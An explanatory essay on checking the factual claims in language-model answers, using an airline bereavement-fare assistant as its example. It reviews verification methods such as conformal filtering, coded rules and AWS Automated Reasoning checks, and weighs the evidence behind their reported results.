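A cheap checker that works well on easy questions can be overconfident on hard ones. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, Hajihashemi and Shen (2026) extend the method to several cheap checkers, each with its own thresholds and a weight. For each answer, the software picks a checker at random, favouring those with higher weights. It combines the checker's score with the share of the model's other attempts at the question that gave the same answer. It then uses the combined score to decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or run the strong check.

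After each answer, the software multiplies every checker's weight by exp(−η · loss), where

loss = λ · (score − truth)² + (1 − λ) · cost

Truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. If λ is 0.5, a checker that costs 0.1 and scores a wrong answer 0.9 has a loss of about 0.46. A score of 0.2 would reduce the loss to 0.07. The software gets the truth only from strong checks, and only about the checker it picked. It therefore divides the accuracy term by the probability of getting that information, so that a checker it rarely picks doesn't look better than it is.

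In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and two small Qwen models were the cheap checkers. They cost 10% and 20% as much as a strong check. The table gives the share of problems solved, and in brackets the average cost of checking one answer, where a strong check costs 1:

| Task | Smaller checker alone | Larger checker alone | Both checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67.8% (0.37) | 69.8% (0.34) | 73.3% (0.31) |
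| Logic puzzles | 75.0% (0.37) | 72.5% (0.40) | 85.5% (0.37) |
| Trivia | 80.3% (0.29) | 80.5% (0.34) | 83.3% (0.28) |
| Algebra | 92.7% (0.27) | 93.8% (0.37) | 96.7% (0.26) |

The combined method was the most accurate and the cheapest on all four tasks. It also kept both error rates below the 20% target. On the maths problems, it accepted 16% of wrong answers, while the smaller checker alone accepted 77% and the larger one alone accepted 58%. The software picked the smaller checker for 55% of easy maths problems and 19% of hard ones, without being given their difficulty.

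Some of the improvement may come from agreement between the model's attempts rather than from switching between checkers. Hajihashemi and Shen call this agreement an important extra signal, since the checkers gave even wrong maths answers average scores of about 0.83. The single checkers seem to have lacked this signal. A builder with only one cheap checker might therefore get much of the benefit by asking the model the same question several times.

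### Limiting how often errors occur

The threshold rule minimises the average loss. Some builders would rather promise that errors stay below a certain rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed an early method for this:

1. Split each answer into claims and score them. The best of their scores came from generating five more answers and counting how many contained the claim.
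2. Have people label the claims in a set of sample answers. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are correct.
3. Sort these cutoffs and choose one high enough for the target. With 50 sample answers and a target of 90%, it is the 46th in increasing order.
4. In new answers, remove every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff.

If the new questions resemble the sample, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims. With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct biographies from 25–30% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

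Such a guarantee can be misleading because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. Rehman and Yeh (2026) later tested a version of the method in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using two older models that searched for documents in several steps. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered answers had no unsupported claims, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and in the worst case it left over 90% of answers empty.

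In that case, only 9.7% of the answers still had any content, and at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. So at least 29% of the answers that a user could read had an unsupported claim, despite the 95% target. The test was harsh because Rehman and Yeh used only 30 questions to set each cutoff, and by the usual formula a 95% target then requires the strictest of the 30. They also scored claims by their similarity to the retrieved documents, which is a weak test of support. A better score would keep more claims, but a builder should still measure errors only among the answers that users see. Chen and colleagues add that the guarantee no longer holds when new questions differ from the sample, as they would after an airline changes its fares.

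*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) describes a way to limit the error rate among the answers that a product shows. A chance constraint requires something to hold with at least a certain probability. The software generates many answers to the same question, has a checker mark the bad ones, and calculates the error rate with a margin of error. If the rate is clearly below the limit, the software generates one more answer and shows it. If the rate is clearly above the limit, or still uncertain after a set number of attempts, it shows nothing.

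A second version of the constraint takes severity into account:

P(C > τ) ≤ ε

C is the total severity of the errors in an answer, τ is the highest total the builder will tolerate, and ε is the largest acceptable chance that C exceeds τ. An airline might score a wrong background fact as 1, a wrong price as 3 and a wrong deadline as 10. With τ = 5 and ε = 0.001, at most one answer in 1,000 could contain a wrong deadline, but smaller errors could be more common.

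Mohandas tested only the version without severity, with an error limit of 40%, which is far too high for an airline. Tighter limits require many more answers. By the published formula, confirming an error rate below 1% takes about 32,000 answers in a row without an error. An airline might do this in advance for a few common questions, but not while a passenger waits. The results also don't quite fit the formula. Confirming a rate below 40% should take at least 17 answers, but the reported average for easy questions is 9.3.

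### Problems with the estimates

The threshold rule relies on guesses for p and L, which is the most obvious objection to it. The airline can improve its estimate of p by having employees check a random sample of claims of each kind. If 9 out of 300 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 5.6%, which puts the break-even L between $0.67 and $2.56. The loss is harder to estimate, but for many claims a rough guess is enough. Checking a deadline would still be the right decision even if the airline had overestimated the harm of a wrong one 20-fold. Misjudging a claim close to the threshold does little damage. If the airline skips a check because it thinks L is $1 when it is really $2, it loses about 2 cents per claim on average.

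Relying on the average loss is a bigger problem. Suppose a kind of claim is harmless to almost everyone, but one reader in 100,000 loses $100,000. The average loss is $1, so with the numbers in the example, the airline would leave the claim unchecked. It would make the same decision if every reader lost $1, but few people would consider the two cases equivalent.

Averages also mislead when errors are most common in the cases where they do the most harm. For example, 90% of passengers might ask ordinary questions, with a 1% chance of error and a loss of 10 cents per error. The other 10% might have unusual circumstances, such as a deceased uncle, with a 21% chance of error and a loss of $10 per error. The average chance of error is 3% and the average loss is $1.09, so under the rule the airline wouldn't check. But the true expected loss is 21 cents per claim, over six times the product of the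 two averages, which makes a check worthwhile. The airline should estimate p and L separately for each group if it can tell them apart. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their method, which controls errors only on average over all answers.

The result also depends on whose loss L measures. A passenger who misses the refund deadline loses $150, but the airline keeps the money unless the passenger complains and wins. If one affected passenger in 50 gets the refund back, a wrong deadline costs the airline an average of 57 cents per reader, which is below the threshold. It costs passengers an average of $28.50 per reader, which is far above it. The airline also notices false alarms more easily, because passengers who don't get an answer phone its call centre. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore check too little. The formula doesn't determine whose losses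 to use, but a product that tells people what they are entitled to should count their losses.

### Fixed rules for some kinds of claim

These problems explain why builders add fixed rules that require a check for certain kinds of claim, whatever the estimates are. An airline might always check ticket prices against the booking record, and refund deadlines and eligibility conditions against the tariff. For products with several constraints, Mohandas similarly suggests enforcing the most important ones without exception and requiring the less important ones to hold only with a certain probability.

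A fixed rule doesn't depend on a guess about a rare disaster, and a manager under pressure to cut costs can't quietly lower L until the check is no longer required. It is also easier to test, because an auditor can look for any refund deadline that reached a passenger without a lookup. However, the airline pays for some unnecessary checks, which matters little when the check is an exact lookup but a lot when the checker often raises false alarms.

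With a pessimistic estimate of L, the threshold rule is still useful for deciding which kinds of claim should have a fixed rule. It can also add checks for claims that no fixed rule covers, such as a background fact that a passenger's travel plans depend on. It should not override a check that a fixed rule requires.

### The Pfizer factors

American advertising law has faced a similar problem since 1972. That year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, ruled on Pfizer's advertisements for Un-Burn, a sunburn treatment. The advertisements claimed that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* (1973), an article in the Duke Law Journal, Pfizer had tested the product's safety on people but not whether it relieved their pain.

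The FTC decided that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they publish it, even if the claim turns out to be true. It reasoned that the maker, not the customer, should bear the risk that a product doesn't work. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) recounts that the FTC called buying a product based on an unsupported claim an "economic gamble".

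How much evidence is enough depends on several considerations, now known as the Pfizer factors. The FTC (1984) listed six of them in a policy statement, and most have a close counterpart in the threshold rule:

| Pfizer factor | Counterpart for an AI product |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | The kinds of claim that get a fixed rule |
| Type of product | The setting, such as medicine or travel |
| Consequences of a false claim | L |
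| Benefits of a truthful claim | B |
| Cost of developing evidence | c |
| Amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable | None |

How likely consumers were to rely on the claim was also a factor in the original decision, and it is part of L here. Safety claims about dangerous products needed stronger evidence than claims that could cost the buyer only a little money.

None of the FTC's factors corresponds to p, the chance that the claim is wrong. This makes sense for a regulator, because an advertiser without evidence can't credibly say that its claim is probably true. A builder can measure how often its model is wrong about deadlines, so it has more reason to consider p. But for a kind of claim with no track record, the FTC's approach of requiring evidence first is safer than guessing a low p.

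Builders might object to the formula for the same reason advertisers objected to the factors. According to the Duke article, an advertiser could weigh them all carefully and the FTC could follow the same steps and reach the opposite conclusion. Stricter standards are more predictable, but they can keep useful information from the public. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) supports the flexible test because the test weighs the harm of allowing false claims against the harm of prohibiting true ones. The paper cites Kellogg's 1984 claims that a high-fibre diet could reduce the risk of some cancers. The Food and Drug Administration objected to the claims, but the FTC and the National Cancer Institute supported Kellogg and prevailed. Pitofsky was hardly neutral about the test, since he ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 1972.

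An advertiser can afford much more evidence per claim than an airline can for its assistant's claims. The advertiser repeats a few claims to millions of people, so even an expensive clinical trial may cost only pennies per customer. The airline can likewise check its refund deadline carefully once for all passengers. But it has to pay for a new check each time a passenger asks for advice about their own situation, such as an uncle's funeral.

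## What the product does with a claim that needs evidence

A builder can have something other than the model produce a claim that needs evidence, check the claim after the model writes it, or hold it back. The first five options below give the model more and more freedom. The last three are for claims the software can't settle alone.

| Option | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
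| Insert the value | Software copies a number from a record or calculates it | Connecting the database | The number is right but the sentence around it is wrong |
| Apply a coded rule | A program works out the answer from the user's facts | Writing and updating the rule | A missing exception gives everyone the same wrong answer |
| Quote approved text | The model picks a passage and the software prints it word for word | Staff time to write passages | The passage answers a different question |
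| Generate with citations | The model writes from fetched sources and cites one per sentence | Search, and longer replies | The reply omits a condition or misreads the source |
| Check, then rewrite or remove | A checker examines the draft | Delay and extra model calls | False alarms remove correct claims |
| Ask the user | The product requests the missing fact | An extra turn | The user misunderstands or gives up |
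| Abstain | The product withholds the claim | The user has to look elsewhere | The claim was correct and useful |
| Pass to a person | An employee answers | Wages and waiting time | The employee relies on the same outdated page |

### Inserted values, approved text and citations

To state a ticket price safely, the model can write a sentence with a gap, such as "Your ticket cost ___", and the software can fill the gap from the booking record. Similarly, a calculator can turn "30 days after your last flight" into a date. But the model still chooses the words around the gap. If it writes "Your refund will be ___", the software will put the correct ticket price into a false claim, so it is better for the software to insert the whole sentence.

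For policy statements, the product shows approved text word for word, so an exception can't get lost in a paraphrase. However, a passage written for everyone may not tell a passenger whether an uncle qualifies under the policy.

A model that writes from sources can adapt its answer to the passenger, but it can also misread an official page. For Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025), researchers at Georgetown University gave GPT-4o the policy manuals of six US states and asked it about SNAP, the food assistance program. Its answers averaged 4.2 to 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy, depending on the state, but only 1.7 to 3.2 for completeness. One answer wrongly listed being 53 to 59 years old among Georgia's eligibility criteria. The model had probably taken this from a passage about the state's work program, so a citation would have led to a real official page.

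### Rules written as code

"Rules as code" means keeping a rule in a form a computer can apply. The airline's program might take the passenger's relationship to the deceased, the date of the last flight and the type of ticket, and return whether the passenger can claim. The model only has to collect these facts and explain the result.

Someone first has to turn the written policy into a program. The Georgetown researchers tested whether GPT-4o could do this. Current models write much better code, but some of its failures had little to do with programming.

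In one experiment, the model filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got none of the income and asset limits right. It did far better on citizenship and work requirements, which vary less between states. With access to the manuals, it got nearly everything right. One exception was how long a Georgia household stays approved before it has to renew. The relevant page was missing from the researchers' collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of reporting the gap.

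In another experiment, the model wrote a program to decide which SNAP applicants in Georgia must register for work. The researchers gave it the right policy excerpt and tried three approaches:

| Approach | Result |
|---|---|
| A simple request | The program relied on the applicant's school status without ever asking for it, which caused a crash |
| Detailed instructions | The best program, but only partly correct, with limits written directly into the code |
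| A summary, then an outline of the logic, then code | The program didn't run, and errors from each step carried over to the next |

Wrong answers are a bigger problem than crashes, because a programmer will notice a crash and fix it. The outline in the third approach exempted every caregiver from registering, although the policy exempts only those who look after a young child or an incapacitated person. A program with that mistake could run without crashing and misinform every other caregiver who used it. Test cases written by policy experts are the obvious way to find such errors, but the researchers had none. An airline could write its own in an hour, including a claim on the last permitted day, a claim one day later, and a claim involving a deceased uncle.

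Once a rule is in code, the software can also enforce it when the model takes actions, such as issuing refunds. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), AI agents without coded rules violated enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs. Coded rules blocked all such violations without making the agents less useful. This result assumes that the code states the policy correctly, which the Georgetown programs failed to do.

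### Automated Reasoning checks

A coded rule can also test an answer that the model has already written. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has sold a product of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, since August 2025. Its designers describe it in An, Bayless and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The airline would first turn its policy into logic:

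1. The software splits the policy document into pieces. A language model turns the statements in each piece into variables and rules.
2. The software merges variables that mean the same thing and combines the rules.
3. Employees review the rules, in formal logic or structured English, and run test questions.

When a passenger asks something, three language models separately translate the question and the drafted answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. A solver, which is a program that works out what follows from logical statements, compares the translations. By default, all three must agree. The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy's rules, M. The answer is valid if

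M ∧ P ⊨ C

which means that the conclusion must be true whenever the rules and premises are.

Suppose the airline has two rules. A passenger can claim if the deceased was a covered relative and the last flight was at most 30 days ago. A passenger can't claim if the last flight was more than 30 days ago. The verdicts would look like this, with recommended responses from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*:

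| Verdict | Example | What the product should do |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A covered relative died, the flight was 10 days ago, and the answer is "You can claim" | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The same answer, but the flight was 60 days ago | Rewrite or block it |
| Satisfiable | The same answer, but the passenger hasn't mentioned the relationship | Add the condition, ask, or show a caveat |
| Impossible | The passenger gives two dates for the same flight | Look for a contradiction in the question or the rules |
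| Translation ambiguous | The models disagree about which flight "travel" means | Ask, or define the variable better |
| No translations | No variable matches the statement | Add one, or treat the statement as unchecked |
| Too complex | The text or the rules exceed the system's limits | Split them up |

Without the second rule, the answer about the flight 60 days ago would be satisfiable instead of invalid, because the first rule covers only claims made in time and doesn't rule out late ones. The second rule may look redundant because people infer it from the first, but a solver doesn't make that inference.

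Each variable must be a number, a true-or-false value or a choice from a fixed list, so the system can't encode free text. Tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions are also difficult for it. A "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The answer may pass if no variable records whether the note is fake.

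Some policies are too vague to encode until someone decides what they mean. An and colleagues found that Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. The airline would have to settle that question for its human agents too.

### What the 99% accuracy figure means

At launch, in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the company advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". It still advertised 99% in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The figure probably refers to what An and colleagues call soundness:

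soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

In their main test, the system made 1,689 decisions about answers to policy questions and wrongly approved 10, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%. Other measures from the same test give a very different picture:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | 98.2% |
| False alarm rate | 85.1% |
| Share of approvals that were right | 94.4% |
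| Share of all decisions that were right | 42.4% |

The system approved very few wrong answers, as its designers intended, but it also did not approve 962 of 1,131 correct ones. An airline that showed only approved answers would leave most passengers without a reply.

The test was harsh because nobody had reviewed the rules the software extracted. In a separate test on Ryanair's policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers that passed from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. That test had only 62 items, and reviewers could see about two-thirds of them while revising the rules.

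The system's explanations can also help the model correct its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, so a passenger could wait up to a minute while the system checks the first answer and three rewrites.

There is little independent evidence about the 99% figure. For *The cure?* (2025), the consultancy tecRacer invented an insurer that covers zombie and vampire attacks, and ran the same questions twice. An answer about 51 zombies was valid in one run and ambiguous in the other, although the question as printed differs by one word ("hold" and "held"). The test is too small to measure accuracy. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) points out that the system approves few of the correct answers, but relies on Amazon's own results.

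A later post, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the 99% to "unambiguous translations". This restriction matters because AWS's documentation describes translation as the most likely source of errors when the rules are right. The solver's logic is reliable, but its input comes from the language models.

Some of the benefit may come from stating the rules clearly. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests contracts against company policies, adding an explicit rule to the original policy text raised a language model's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. The full system, which also applies formal logic, scored 93.4%. An airline could get part of this improvement by rewriting its fare rules, without using a logic solver.

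### Partial answers

A reply often mixes claims that the evidence supports with claims that it doesn't. Instead of withholding the whole reply, the product can decide about each claim separately. Shao (2026), in *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes a way to do this for questions about medicines:

1. A template turns the question into a few claims, such as that a drug is suitable during pregnancy, and records the type of question.
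2. The software compares each claim with each retrieved passage. It scores support, conflict and limitation, meaning that the claim holds only under certain conditions. The scores come from shared words and a list of typical phrases.
3. For each claim, the software keeps the highest score of each kind.
4. Fixed rules, which depend on the type of question, give the claim one of four statuses. The product states a certified claim directly and a condition-limited claim with its condition. It discloses the disagreement behind a conflicting claim and leaves out an omitted one.

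In symbols, the third step is S(c) = maxⱼ s(c, eⱼ), where c is the claim and eⱼ is passage j. One strong passage is therefore enough to support a claim. This helps when a manual mentions a rule only once, but a single outdated leaflet could also be enough to support a claim about a dose.

Here are the results on 319 test questions:

| Method | Critical claims stated without support | Usable claims kept | Right type of reply |
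|---|---|---|---|
| State every claim | 8.8% | 100% | 58.6% |
| Same thresholds for all questions | 0% | 97.3% | 55.2% |
| Full method | 0% | 99.7% | 90.0% |

The type of reply is full, partial, conflict or abstain. The full method scored 90%, barely more than the 89.3% from guessing the type of reply from the type of question alone, without any evidence, and less than the 93.1% from guessing it from the question type and the kind of source.

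There are also reasons to be cautious about the 0%. Automatically generated labels determined which claims counted as supported, and when people separately reviewed 100 items, they agreed with only 73 of the labels. Most disagreements were about whether a claim needed a condition attached, and that condition is often what matters to a patient. About 94% of the claims in the test were usable, so there was also little to leave out.

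The four statuses still suit an airline. The ticket price would be certified, and the advice to send the form later would be condition-limited. If two current pages gave different deadlines, the deadline would count as conflicting.

### Questions, abstention and human agents

If a claim depends on a fact about the user, the product has to find out which fact is missing. GOV.UK Chat sometimes missed these gaps, but a formal check can find them. When the verdict is "satisfiable," Automated Reasoning checks return one scenario where the answer is true and one where it is false. For example, if the scenarios differ only in the passenger's relationship to the deceased, the product should ask the user what the relationship is.

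An open question usually works best. To answer "Was the deceased a close relative?", the passenger has to guess how the airline defines "close relative". If the question is "How was the person related to you?", the software can apply that definition to the answer.

If the product withholds a claim, it should tell the user which one. A passenger who reads nothing about a deadline may assume there isn't one. A message such as "We can't confirm the deadline for your ticket" at least alerts them to check.

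A human agent needs the passenger's question, the facts collected so far and the reason the check failed, so that the passenger doesn't have to start again. The agent should also see the tariff before the model's draft. The Los Angeles caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions, and an agent who only approves a draft could do the same.

### Showing text before the check is finished

Most chat products stream replies, showing the text as the model writes it. *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025) points out that users then see parts of the reply before any monitoring or correction. If a wrong deadline appears for three seconds and then vanishes, a passenger may still remember it.

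*The Streaming Rollback Problem* (tianpan.co, 2026) calls the two basic designs "stream-then-regret" and "buffer-then-reveal". Stream-then-regret shows text immediately and stops if a check fails, while buffer-then-reveal shows nothing until every check has finished. By default, the software described in OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* waits for the checks, while the software described in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* releases each piece of text before checking it. A builder who never looks at this setting may be showing users unchecked claims.

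A compromise is to hold back one piece at a time. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a mode that scans each piece before releasing it. NVIDIA's software also gives the checker some of the preceding text, in case a sentence spans two pieces. This works well for catching insults or card numbers, but it can't test whether an answer is complete. If a piece ends with "You can send the form later", the checker doesn't yet have the next sentence, which may mention the exception for cheap tickets. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, Automated Reasoning checks don't support streaming.

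It is often better to check claims before the model starts writing. A price or a deadline doesn't depend on how the model words the reply, so the software can look it up first. It can then stream sentences that contain only approved text and the values it looked up.

The product can also check claims while the model is still reasoning, before it writes anything for the user. The software in *interwhen* (2026) runs its checks alongside the model and interrupts only when it finds a violation, so a correct answer takes no longer. Actions that change something, such as issuing a refund, have to wait for the check. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) checks mathematical claims in a similar way, on an ordinary processor while the model keeps running on a graphics chip. Both methods need claims that a program can extract and test quickly, so they suit fare calculations better than vague policy language.

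### Outdated sources

All of these checks can fail if the source is out of date. Suppose the airline cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 last month, but the product still uses the old tariff. The coded rule, the approved text and the cited page all have the 90-day deadline, so support checks and automated reasoning checks would both pass a claim that the deadline is 90 days. Running more checks against the same source wouldn't catch the error.

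Some safeguards make a product more likely to enforce outdated rules. AWS lets a builder lock a live product to a numbered version of its rules, so that edits to a draft can't break it. But if a deadline in those rules changes, the live product keeps enforcing the old one until someone deploys a new version.

AWS's refinement tool reads the revised document, proposes changes to the rules, and shows which saved tests would pass or fail. An employee then accepts or rejects the changes. The tests need updating too, because a test that expects 90 days will fail once the rule is correct, and a hurried employee might reject the correction.

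Old rules also interfere with search, since last year's fare rule may differ from this year's by a single number. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) tested question answering on facts that change over time. All five models tested were more accurate when given only the relevant facts still in force than when given the 50 most similar facts. They also used 4.7 to 7.7 times fewer tokens with only the current facts.

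The airline should still keep the old rule, because a passenger who bought a ticket before the change may be entitled to 90 days. Each rule therefore needs a start date, an end date and a statement of whether it applies by date of purchase, travel or claim.

It also helps to give each rule a review date and an employee responsible for it. If nobody has confirmed the rule by that date, the product stops stating it and refers passengers to an agent. If someone forgets an update, more passengers have to call, but the product doesn't give them a wrong deadline.

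### The airline's finished reply

Suppose the airline's current tariff allows claims up to 30 days after the last flight on the ticket and covers uncles. Passengers can apply after booking unless they have a Basic ticket, the cheapest type. The tariff doesn't mention whether the discount applies to taxes and fees.

The passenger is logged in, so the software can read the booking, which is for a Standard ticket with the last flight on 12 February. Another problem with the original reply is that it told someone who already had a ticket to "book now", which could only be useful for another flight.

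The product first asks how the deceased was related to the passenger, who answers that he was an uncle. It then handles the five claims like this:

| Original claim | What the product does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Many airlines offer bereavement fares | Leaves it out, because the passenger asked about this airline | No longer in the reply |
| Your ticket cost $840 | Inserts the price from the booking record | $840 |
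| Within 90 days of travel | Applies the coded rule and calculates the date | 14 March |
| If the deceased was a close relative | Asks the passenger, then applies the tariff's definition | Uncles qualify |
| Book now and send the form later | Uses approved text that includes the exception | Not for Basic tickets |

The passenger finally sees this reply, with links to the tariff and to a human agent:

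> We're sorry about the death of your uncle. You can apply for our bereavement fare on your $840 ticket. The form is due by 14 March, 30 days after your last flight. You can also apply after booking another ticket, unless it is a Basic ticket. We can't confirm whether the discount covers taxes and fees, but you can ask an agent.

The passenger now has the right deadline as a date, knows that an uncle counts, and learns about the exception before buying another ticket. The original reply would have let them file up to two months late.

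However, the passenger had to answer a question and wait for the lookups, and some passengers will leave at that point. Someone comparing airlines would miss the background fact. A passenger who isn't logged in would get the 30-day rule but no price or date. The reply can still be wrong, for example if the software opens the wrong booking or an employee coded the list of relatives incorrectly.

The question about taxes and fees will keep going to an agent until the airline amends its tariff. If the airline records why it passes questions to agents, it can see which missing rule to write next.
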